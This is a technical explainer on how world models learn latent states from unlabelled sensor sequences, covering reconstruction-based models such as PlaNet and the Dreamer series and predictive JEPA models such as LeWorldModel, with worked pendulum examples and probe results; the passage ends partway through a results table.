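# Learning World Models from Unlabelled Sensory Sequences, and Whether Their Latent States Match the Environment

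## What it means to recover an environment's hidden state

A world model is a machine-learning system that forms an internal description of an environment and predicts how that description changes over time, usually in response to an agent's actions. Engineers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can predict the results of actions before taking them. The training data is often just a recording of camera images, joint readings or other sensor data in time order, without labels for where the objects are or how fast they move. Most models compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers, and it is an open question how closely those numbers match the quantities that determine how the environment changes.

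Whether a model recovers the hidden state matters in practice because a planner that searches through imagined futures can only account for what the model's internal description contains. A person who wants to give the agent a goal, such as keeping a pole upright, also needs to know which part of that description represents the pole.

### States, observations and models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the problem with four functions, and most of the literature uses some version of them. The environment state s consists of the variables that, together with the agent's action a, determine what happens next. The transition function f turns one state into the following one:

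sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The agent never receives s. It receives an observation x, which an observation map g, such as a camera, produces from the state:

xₜ = g(sₜ)

Both f and g are unknown to the learner, which has to supply two functions of its own. An encoder h computes a latent state z from the observations and actions so far:

zₜ = h(x₁, …, xₜ; a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A transition model f̂ then predicts the next latent state, with the hat marking an estimate:

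ẑₜ₊₁ = f̂(zₜ, aₜ)

The world model consists of the encoder and the transition model. Feeding each of the transition model's predictions back in as its next input produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted latent states. Some models add a decoder that turns a latent state back into an image. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), treats the decoder as optional. If the environment is noisy, the model uses probability distributions instead of deterministic functions.

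"Unlabelled" here means that the training data contain neither state labels, such as a measured angle attached to each image, nor rewards. A reward is a number that scores the agent's performance, and it works as a weak label because it steers the model towards whatever matters for one task. Without either, the model learns by predicting one part of the data from another, a method usually called self-supervised learning and described by Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023) in *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*. Researchers differ on whether a world model includes reward prediction. Zidan and colleagues report that researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, often count a reward predictor as part of the world model. More recent work, according to *LaLa-World* (2026), defines a world model as a predictor of future states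 and leaves the planner to search for actions that lead to a goal image.

Unlabelled data may or may not include a record of actions. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses video alone, while *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) uses images and recorded motor commands. Google DeepMind's Genie falls in between because it learned from internet video with no record of actions, but formed its own action-like variables to explain the changes between frames.

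### A pendulum on film

Suppose a camera films a stiff rod, 1.5 metres long, swinging from a hinge at 20 frames per second. The environment state is a pair of numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. Huang (2023), in *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data*, gives the equations of motion for such a rod: θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −(3g/2L) sin θ, where g is here the acceleration due to gravity and L the length. For this rod the factor 3g/2L is 9.81, or roughly 10. Over the 0.05 seconds between two frames, the transition function is then approximately

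θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.05 ωₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − 0.5 sin θₜ + 0.05 aₜ

where a is the angular acceleration from a motor at the hinge, and is zero when the rod swings freely. (Simulated pendulums often include a friction term as well.)

For the pendulum, the observation map is the camera. Chen and colleagues point out that a colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, far more than the two that describe the pendulum's state. They also note that a single frame doesn't give the full state, because it shows the angle but not the velocity.

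Two free-swinging pendulums are both at θ = 0.20 radians (about 11 degrees), but pendulum A is moving outwards at ω = 1.0 radians per second and pendulum B is moving back at ω = −1.0. Their current frames are identical. One frame later, A is at 0.25 and B is at 0.15. If both cases are equally common, the best guess of the next angle from one frame, under squared error, is the average, 0.20, which is wrong by 0.05 every time. A larger network would not help, because a single frame does not show velocity. Researchers use the term aliasing when different environment states produce the same observation, and they call an environment partially observable when a single observation does not determine its state.

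With a second frame, the encoder can calculate the velocity. If the angles are 0.20 and 0.25, the velocity at the first frame is (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 1.0. Gravity then reduces this by 0.5 × sin 0.20, or about 0.10, which leaves 0.90 at the second frame. The third frame must therefore show an angle of 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.295. If the motor had been pushing with a = 4 between the first two frames, the velocity at the second frame would have been 1.10, but the two images would have looked the same. This is why the encoder takes past actions as well as past observations.

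In *Embed to Control*, Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015) applied this remedy by stacking two consecutive images into one input when they learned to swing up a simulated pendulum from 48-by-48-pixel images. They also noted that such coarse images made exact control difficult. Velocity suffers most, as a rough calculation shows. A rod reaching from the centre to the edge of such an image is 24 pixels long, so its tip moves one pixel for about every 0.04 radians. At 20 frames per second, misplacing the tip by one pixel in one frame shifts the estimated velocity by about 0.8 radians per second.

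Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the effect of missing history in CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They tested TD-MPC2, which learns partly from rewards, and LeWM, which does not. With three frames of input, the error in reading velocities from the latent state was 10 to 11 per cent of the error under a control with shuffled targets. With one frame, it rose to about 130 per cent, so the latent state held no usable velocity information. When they supplied the true velocities alongside the single frame, the error fell below 2 per cent.

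Two frames are enough to determine the state of a pendulum in plain view. If the pendulum swings behind a screen, even the full history may leave its state uncertain. A latent state can then encode at most a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

The first researchers to train neural world models already dealt with missing velocities. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), Schmidhuber trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the next sensor inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals that served as rewards. A second network learned to act with its help. In one experiment, the task was to balance a pole on a cart without any velocity readings. Before learning, the pole fell after about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted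 more than 1,000 steps, although the best results came when hand-written equations replaced the learned model. Watter and colleagues applied the idea to raw images in 2015. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) introduced the modern version, in which an encoder compressed each video-game frame into 32 numbers and a recurrent network predicted how those numbers would change. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, they trained an agent entirely inside an environment generated by the model and then transferred it to the real game.

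### Prediction, information and coordinates

A latent state can succeed in three separate ways. It can support predictions of future observations. It can hold all the information in the environment state, so that someone who knew the encoding could compute s exactly from z. And it can hold that information in coordinates that a person would recognise, such as one number for the angle and another for the velocity. The table gives six possible latent states for pendulums A and B.

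| Latent state | Pendulum A | Pendulum B | Frames it can predict | Whole state? | Recognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle only | 0.20 | 0.20 | none reliably | no | yes |
| Next angle only, θ + 0.05ω | 0.25 | 0.15 | the next one | no | yes |
| Kinetic and potential energy | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.20) | none reliably | no | yes |
| Angle and velocity | (0.20, 1.00) | (0.20, −1.00) | all | yes | yes |
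| Rotated mixture | (0.92, 0.44) | (−0.68, −0.76) | all | yes | no |
| Cubic mixture | (1.20, 2.73) | (−0.80, −1.51) | all | yes | no |

Short-range prediction does not require the whole state. A latent state that stores only the next angle predicts the next frame perfectly, but it assigns the same value, 0.25, to pendulum A and to a third pendulum that hangs motionless for an instant at 0.25 radians. Two frames ahead, A will be at 0.295 and the third pendulum at 0.244. Requiring longer predictions fixes this problem, because the latent state must then separate any two states whose later frames differ. It still need not record anything that never affects the frames. For example, the equation for a freely swinging rod does not contain the rod's mass, so a model can predict films of such rods perfectly without it. If a motor of fixed torque drives rods of different masses, the mass affects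 the motion and becomes part of the state.

Familiar quantities can also fail to describe the full state. Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as an alternative pair of state variables for a pendulum. Taken literally, that pair is incomplete because energy has no direction. A and B have the same two energies (here divided by the rod's moment of inertia) but different futures.

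The last two rows of the table show why a latent state can predict the pendulum's motion and preserve all the information about its state without having recognisable coordinates. The rotated mixture stores 0.6θ + 0.8ω and −0.8θ + 0.6ω. The cubic mixture stores z₁ = θ + ω³ and z₂ = ω + z₁³. Both mixtures are reversible. In the cubic case, ω = z₂ − z₁³ and then θ = z₁ − ω³, which for pendulum A recovers exactly ω = 1.00 and θ = 0.20. A transition model for the cubic coordinates can undo the mixture, apply the pendulum equations and mix the result again, which takes A from (1.20, 2.73) to (0.98, 1.84).

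The same construction works for any environment and any reversible map r from states to latent states. If the transition model is f̂ = r ∘ f ∘ r⁻¹ (undo r, apply f, apply r), it predicts exactly the same frames as a model that uses the original variables. A training objective that only scores predicted frames therefore gives angle and velocity the same score as the cubic mixture. Choosing between them requires further assumptions about the data or the model, and identifiability theorems state which assumptions are enough.

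Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with a method that estimates how many variables a filmed system needs, then compresses the video into that many numbers. For a double pendulum, which has two angles and two velocities, the method estimated 4.7 variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), and the researchers settled on four. These predicted the motion well. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the other two matched nothing the team tried, including velocities, energies and various combinations. A small neural network could still accurately recover the positions, velocities and energies from all four variables together, so the information was spread across them in a form that one-to-one comparisons would miss.

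Mathematically equivalent coordinates may also differ in how easily a network learns them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the camera in CartPole with reversible scrambling layers, which lose no information. Control using LeWM succeeded with zero or one layer and failed with two or three.

### Matching "up to" a transformation

Exact agreement with a physicist's variables is too much to expect, so researchers say that a latent state matches the true one "up to" some transformation they are willing to ignore. It matches up to rotation if rotating the whole latent space lines it up with the true variables. Before that rotation, the individual axes have no meaning on their own, but the distances between states are already correct. Pendulums A and B are 2.0 units apart in angle and velocity (treated as plain numbers) and 2.0 apart in the rotated mixture. In the cubic mixture they are 4.7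 apart, so no rotation can line that mixture up with the true variables.

When latent states are discrete, a model recovers them up to relabelling if it finds the right groups but numbers them in an arbitrary order. For example, a model might sort pendulum states into four groups by which side the rod is on and which way it is moving. A user then needs only a list that matches the model's numbers to the true groups. For continuous variables, the equivalent is recovering the right variables in a different order, such as velocity then angle instead of angle then velocity.

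A looser standard, up to an affine map, also permits stretching, slanting and shifting. Schmidt and colleagues use it to compare encoders from independent training runs. On average over three control tasks, an affine map from one encoder to another explained more than 95 per cent of the variance for world2vec, against 43 per cent for DreamerV3, a widely used model that learns from images and rewards. Columbia Engineering reports that the double pendulum variables were different at every restart, which leaves open whether they differed by a rotation or by something closer to the cubic mixture. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement with the environment, since two encoders can both miss the same part of the environment's state.

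### Probes and R²

To test a latent state against known variables, researchers use a probe. They freeze the trained world model, collect its latent states for situations in which the true state is known, and train a small separate predictor to read, say, the velocity from them. State labels enter only at this point, and the world model does not learn from them. The usual score is R², the share of a variable's variance that the predictions explain:

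R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

If the true velocities are −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 and the probe predicts −0.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the squared errors add up to 0.10. The true velocities' squared deviations from their mean add up to 2.50, so R² is 1 − 0.10/2.50 = 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1 and one that always predicts the mean velocity scores 0, but a probe's score on new data can be negative.

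The type of probe determines which transformations the test ignores. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant, so it recovers angle and velocity perfectly from the rotated mixture. On the cubic mixture, with angles and velocities spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear probe reaches an R² of only 0.86 for the angle and 0.65 for the velocity, although the mixture preserves all the information about both. A non-linear probe that can compute cubes scores 1 on both. A low linear score may therefore reflect a non-linear encoding rather than lost information. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in the pendulum study in *Recovered or Memorized?*, which compares latent states with observations only after an affine map.

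Non-linear probes carry the opposite risk. An encoder that only copied two raw frames into its latent state would pass the test with a large enough probe, because the probe could find the rod in each image and subtract the angles. High probe scores also don't measure how accurate the transition model is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by adding noise to the transitions of a simulated CartPole while keeping the latent state equal to the true one. The probes still scored a perfect 1 as the predictions and the agent's reward got worse. Their definition of a faithful world model therefore sets a separate condition on the transitions.

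## Learning states by reconstructing observations

If a decoder can redraw a camera image from a latent state, the state must contain most of what the image showed. Many world models are therefore trained to reduce the difference between each observation and the decoder's copy of it, with the observation itself as the target.

### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, from which most of these models descend. Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over latent states, usually a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number. Training draws z at random from this distribution, by adding noise of size σ to μ, and passes it to the decoder. The loss, averaged over such draws, has two parts:

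loss = −ln p(x | z) + KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

The first part is the reconstruction error. If the decoder treats every pixel as a bell curve of width 1, this part equals half the sum of squared pixel differences, plus a constant. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's output with a fixed reference distribution p(z), the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single latent number it comes to

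½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every image, but z then contains no information about the image. An encoder that outputs μ = 1 with σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to 2.31 nats. Training therefore favours keeping a detail in z only if doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

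In their 2018 model, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the encoder, a variational autoencoder, on single frames, so information about velocity could only come from the recurrent network, which they trained separately.

### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained the encoder and the transition model together in an agent named PlaNet. Their design, the recurrent state-space model, splits the latent state in two. A recurrent network computes a deterministic memory m (the papers write h), and the model draws a stochastic part z from a probability distribution. Each time step has four stages:

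1. The recurrent network updates the memory from the previous step: mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. Before the new frame arrives, the model computes a forecast of the stochastic part, the prior p(zₜ | mₜ).
3. After the frame xₜ arrives, the encoder computes a corrected distribution, the posterior q(zₜ | mₜ, xₜ), and draws zₜ from it.
4. The decoder redraws the frame from mₜ and zₜ.

During a rollout there are no frames, so the model draws zₜ from the prior instead of the posterior. This prior is a learned prediction of zₜ, whereas the variational autoencoder's prior is a fixed bell curve. The KL divergence between posterior and prior therefore measures how much the frame added to what the model could already predict.

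Redrawing a single frame of a pendulum requires only the angle, but the KL term also trains the model to store velocity in its latent state. Suppose each image fixes the angle to within 0.01 radians. Pendulums A and B from the previous section are both at 0.20, and one frame later they are at 0.25 and 0.15. If the memory holds no velocity, the best forecast for both is a bell curve centred on 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the KL divergence is 1.63 nats for each. If the memory does hold the velocity, the forecast can match the posterior and the divergence falls to zero, so storing the velocity lowers the loss at every frame.

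Hafner and colleagues argue that a model needs both a deterministic and a stochastic part. A purely deterministic model predicts a single future even when several are possible, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information because every step adds fresh noise. It could in theory learn to set the noise to zero for some latent numbers, but training may not find that solution. On six simulated control tasks, the model with both parts did better than either alternative, and the agent failed to learn without the stochastic part. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the stochastic part mattered because the initial states were partly hidden, which made the tasks look random to the agent, or because the noise led the planner to choose safer actions.

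PlaNet learned from 64-by-64-pixel images, and its latent state had 200 numbers in the memory and 30 in the stochastic part. To choose an action, it compared the predicted rewards of 1,000 candidate 12-step action sequences and refined the best ones over ten rounds. After 1,000 episodes, it scored 821 on swinging up a pole on a cart and 662 on making a simulated cheetah run. D4PG, a strong method without a world model, scored 862 and 524 on the same tasks after 100,000 episodes. PlaNet used its decoder only in training, since the planner never generated images.

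### DreamerV3

Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, replaces the search over action sequences with two more networks. An actor chooses actions and a critic estimates future rewards, and both learn from rollouts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which keeps the recurrent state-space model and minimises

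loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | mₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here r is the reward, c records whether the episode continues, q is the posterior and p is the prior. During training, sg ("stop-gradient") treats the enclosed distribution as fixed. Splitting PlaNet's single KL term into two lets training give ten times as much weight to improving the forecast as to simplifying the latent state.

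| Term | What it mainly trains | Effect on the latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | encoder, memory and decoder | keeps whatever reduces pixel error |
| Reward and continuation | encoder, memory and two small predictors | keeps what predicts rewards and endings, however few pixels it covers |
| Dynamics, weight 1 | memory and forecast | keeps what helps to predict the next z, such as velocity |
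| Representation, weight 0.1 | encoder | drops detail that the forecast cannot anticipate |

The max(1, …) switches off both KL terms once the divergence falls below 1 nat. Without it, training could settle on a z that is easy to forecast because it contains no information.

DreamerV3's stochastic part consists of several categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the second version of Dreamer introduced categorical variables to improve performance on Atari games. One advantage is that a categorical variable can give half its probability to "left" and half to "right", whereas a single bell curve that covers both also covers everything in between.

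Rewards are a weak kind of label, so it matters how much of the latent state depends on them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested this in DreamerV3 on 14 tasks by blocking either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state, while the rest of the agent trained as usual. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 still needs rewards to train its actor and critic, but it learns most of its useful latent state without them.

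With a single set of training settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Atari games. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. That task requires finding 12 items in sequence in a randomly generated world. Every agent the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, but the team used a version of the game in which blocks are easier to break. Scientific American (2025) reports that finding a diamond took about nine days of continuous play, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human.

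### Dreamer 4 and later work

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) moved unlabelled training to the start. They first train an autoencoder for their agent, Dreamer 4, on recorded Minecraft video. They hide up to 90 per cent of each image and train the autoencoder to reconstruct the whole image. The loss combines squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity. A narrow layer between the encoder and decoder is used instead of a KL penalty to limit how much information can pass.

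A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters then learns the transitions between latent states while the encoder stays frozen. Training adds noise to the latent states in a sequence, and the transformer learns to restore the clean states, given the actions. At run time, it starts from pure noise and produces each new latent state in four passes, whereas ordinary diffusion models often need 64 or more. Training uses rewards only after this stage, so they never influence the encoder.

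Dreamer 4 has no recurrent memory, so its transformer can use only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since extended to cover Dreamer 4, notes that the model is slower to sample from than earlier Dreamers but accurate enough to train an agent entirely on its rollouts.

Dreamer 4 needed few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only some of those hours. They scored its predictions on a scale where 0 per cent was the result of training with no actions and 100 per cent was the result of training with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, it scored 53 per cent for pixel accuracy and 75 per cent for image structure. With 100 hours, about 4 per cent of the total, it scored 85 and 100 per cent.

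The finished agent started by imitating human players and then improved by practising inside the world model, never in the real game. It obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes, and an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29 per cent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, obtained the pickaxe in 11 per cent. The researchers also had a person play inside the world model, which generated every frame. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model.

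Researchers were still building on these designs in late 2026. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from DreamerV3 and two related models, TWISTER, which replaces DreamerV3's recurrent network with a transformer, and R2I, which replaces it with a structured state-space model. *DreamFormer* (2026) applies reward-free training to robot arms. Its world model learns from recordings of unstructured play, and the agent then learns tasks inside the model by matching the latent states of expert demonstrations. The paper argues for this order on the grounds that a model trained alongside an agent on one task learns a latent state that suits only that task.

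### Why small objects can disappear

Pixel error weights each object by its size and contrast, regardless of its importance to the task. Take a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels in which a white ball covers four pixels on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Leaving the ball out gives a squared error of 4. Making the background too bright by 0.05 adds 4,092 × 0.05², or about 10. Correcting the background therefore reduces the error more than drawing the ball does. Drawing the ball in the wrong place, with no overlap, is worse than leaving it out. It gives an error of 8, because both the missing ball and the misplaced one count.

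The information penalty makes this worse. With half the squared error as the reconstruction loss, reconstructing the ball correctly lowers the loss by 2 nats. If the ball could be in any of 1,024 places, recording which one adds ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence. With the KL term at full weight, as in PlaNet, the loss is therefore lower if the encoder leaves out the ball. If the model can use earlier frames to narrow the ball down to two places, recording the right one adds only 0.7 nats. But it can do this only if it recorded the ball in those frames, so the loss does little to push a model that begins by leaving out the ball toward tracking it.

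DreamerV3's smaller weight on the encoder also reduces the penalty to 0.7 nats. Hafner and colleagues chose the low weight partly for games where individual pixels matter. Even so, the possible 2-nat reduction in loss is small compared with the errors from the rest of the image, and training may not achieve it.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report this kind of failure in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained DreamerV3 and four other world models on Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and let an independent player choose the actions during rollouts. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollouts, even though the model was trained to predict rewards and every point in Pong depends on the ball.

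To test whether the ball had received too little weight, they added a second reconstruction loss, the average squared error over the ball's pixels alone. At the strength they chose for DreamerV3, each pixel of a four-pixel ball would count about 100 times as much as a background pixel. They then trained new players entirely on images from each model and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The score with DreamerV3 rose from −19.2 to −13.4, and the scores with three other models rose by 9 to 12 points. The score with the fifth model, STORM, stayed at −21. STORM's main fault was a poor response to actions, which a better picture of the ball does not fix.

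Each pair of models had the same data and the same number of training updates, so the extra weight on the ball probably caused the improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Lu and colleagues trained only three models per condition and chose the strength of the extra loss using the same scores that they report. All the players remained far from the maximum score of 21, so neglect of the ball explains only part of the failure. The method also requires a person to decide which object matters and mark it in some example frames, so the data are no longer fully unlabelled.

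Dreamer 4 may have a similar weakness. Hafner and colleagues report that the small pictures of items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, although they did not test whether the pictures' size is the cause.

### Collapse and inspection

Reconstruction gives strong protection against collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same latent state. The decoder could then produce only one image, at best the average of all frames. The reconstruction error would be as large as the variation in the data, so training strongly pushes the encoder to separate the frames. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that JEPA models lack this protection because they predict future latent states without reconstructing observations. A constant latent state would make their predictions perfect, so they need a separate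 loss term to prevent it.

If the KL penalty outweighs the reconstruction term, the stochastic part of the latent state can still stop carrying information about the observation, which is why DreamerV3 switches the penalty off below 1 nat. The missing Pong ball shows that the latent state can also lose a single object while the rest of the reconstructed image stays sharp.

A decoder also lets people see what a model predicts. Lu and colleagues noticed the missing ball by watching rollouts, and a human player could judge Dreamer 4's model by trying to build a wall in it. Neither check required a probe or access to the true environment state.

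Such images can still mislead. The decoder learns from the same pixel error as the encoder, so it may omit a ball even when the latent state contains its position. It can also add a plausible texture learned from the training data that the latent state does not specify. How good the rollouts look may also depend on who chooses the actions. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the models produced visually consistent games when the agents trained alongside them played, and the faults appeared only with the independent player.

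## Learning states by predicting the next representation

A model that has to redraw every image uses much of its capacity on details that have no effect on what happens next. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design without a decoder, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its encoder h turns both the current and the next observation into latent states, and its transition model f̂ predicts the next latent state from the current one. Training measures the error between the predicted and the actual latent state:

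L_pred = ‖f̂(h(xₜ), aₜ) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²

This loss does not measure pixel error, so the encoder can leave details out. Researchers have applied the design to small control tasks and, in V-JEPA 2, to large collections of video. Its weakness is that the encoder also computes the target, so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict, even if the model learns nothing about the environment.

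### Why the bare loss leads to collapse

Suppose the encoder outputs the same vector c for every observation, and the transition model returns c for every action. Then

L_pred = ‖f̂(c, aₜ) − c‖²

= ‖c − c‖² = 0

A squared error cannot be negative, so this constant encoder minimises the loss, although its latent state contains no information. Milder shrinkage also lowers the loss. For example, halving all latent states and predictions divides the loss by four without improving the predictions.

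In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this loss alone on three simple games. For nearly every game variable, even large non-linear probes did no better than guessing the mean. In Pong, probes on an untrained encoder reached an average R² of about 0.88, so training had removed information that was there at the start.

### Preventing collapse

Contrastive methods require each prediction to match the true next observation better than it matches unrelated ones, called negatives. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, uses a loss of this form:

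L = −ln [exp(score of the true next observation) / Σ exp(score of each candidate)]

The sum is over all the candidates, which are the true observation and the negatives. A constant encoder gives every candidate the same score, so with 128 candidates its loss stays at ln 128, or about 4.85. An encoder that lets the model pick out the true observation brings the loss close to zero.

Other methods keep a second copy of the encoder to compute the targets. This target encoder follows the main one slowly. If θ stands for the main encoder's weights and ξ for the target encoder's, each update sets

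ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.99, the target encoder moves one per cent of the way towards the main encoder at each update. Training treats the targets as fixed, so it cannot lower the loss by moving them towards the predictions. This often works, but a constant encoder would still give perfect predictions, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the procedure does not generally minimise any well-defined objective. In Li's experiments, an agent with a target encoder learned three simulated control tasks about as well as competing agents when the background was plain. When coloured balls bounced behind the robot, its reward stayed near the starting level on all three tasks. Li suspects that the latent state recorded the balls' motion instead of the robot's.

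VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) adds explicit penalties. For each latent number zⱼ, it computes the variance across a batch of observations and adds

max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. A constant encoder pays a penalty of almost 1 for every latent number. Since an encoder could avoid this penalty by copying one useful number many times, VICReg also penalises covariance between different latent numbers. PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model, builds on these penalties. Its full loss has seven terms and six adjustable weights, and Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations of weights to tune it for a single task.

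SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation) replaces the separate penalties with one test of the whole distribution. Balestriero and LeCun introduced it in 2025 as the only protection against collapse in LeJEPA, a general method for learning representations. SIGReg pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same width in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg picks random directions u and reduces each latent state to a single number, its projection p = u · z. For every direction it then computes the Epps–Pulley statistic

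T = ∫ w(t) |(1/N) Σₙ exp(i t pₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

where N is the number of latent states and w(t) is a weighting function. The first term inside the bars, the empirical characteristic function, summarises the distribution of the projections. The second is its value for a standard bell curve. If every latent state is zero, the first term equals 1 for all t, but at t = 1 a bell curve would give 0.61, so the statistic is positive. SIGReg averages T over all the directions. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches.

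SIGReg penalises some dependencies between coordinates that VICReg misses. For example, let z₁ follow a standard normal distribution, and let z₂ equal z₁ or −z₁ with equal probability. Both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg imposes no penalty, even though they always have the same magnitude. But half of the points land exactly on zero when projected onto the diagonal, (z₁ + z₂)/√2. SIGReg penalises this because the projection is not normally distributed.

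Collapse is also impossible if the encoder never changes. DINO-WM trains only a transition model, using the frozen image encoder DINOv2, which was pretrained on about 124 million images. But the latent state can then contain only what DINOv2 extracts.

### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, the LeWM of the CartPole experiments described earlier, combines next-state prediction with SIGReg. Its encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, which turns one image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. The transition model is a transformer with about 10 million parameters. It receives up to three recent latent states along with the actions. Maes and colleagues train both parts together, on one graphics processor in a few hours, with the loss

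L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the batch of latent states and SIGReg uses 1,024 random directions. The training data are 10,000 or 20,000 recorded episodes per task, with actions but no rewards. The weight of 0.1 needs little tuning. On Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the success rate stayed above 80 per cent for weights from 0.01 to 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5.

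To set a goal, the user supplies an image of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g. The planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method:

1. It draws 300 random action sequences from a bell curve. Each covers five model steps, or 25 steps in the environment.
2. The transition model rolls out each sequence, and the planner computes the squared distance between the final latent state and z_g.
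3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal and fits a new bell curve to them.
4. It repeats the procedure, up to 30 times on Push-T and 10 times on the other tasks.

The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a new image and plans again. Planning takes less than a second and is about 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which uses roughly 200 times as many vectors per image.

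The other three tasks are Two-Room, where a dot moves through a door into the next room; Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target pose; and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube in three dimensions. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, who built a faster variant that predicts several steps ahead at once, list these success rates in per cent:

| Task | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
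|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97 | 100 | 87 |
| Reacher | 78 | 79 | 86 |
| Push-T | 78 | 74 | 96 |
| Cube | 65 | 86 | 74 |
| Average | 79.5 | 84.8 | 85.8 |

LeWorldModel's average is well above PLDM's but only one point above DINO-WM's. Even that lead is uncertain, because Maes and colleagues report 92 per cent for DINO-WM on Push-T in a test with three training runs. They tested each run on the same 50 episodes, so a four-point gap is a difference of two episodes. Achituve and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel and tested it on 200 unseen episodes per task. They measured 88 per cent on Two-Room, 84 on Reacher, 93 on Push-T and 69 on Cube, slightly below the original figures on three of the four tasks.

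### What LeWorldModel's latent state contains

Maes and colleagues trained probes to read three quantities from the latent states on Push-T. The table gives the correlation between each probe's output and the true value, first for linear probes and then for non-linear ones.

| Quantity | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
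| Block position | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.902 / 0.990 |

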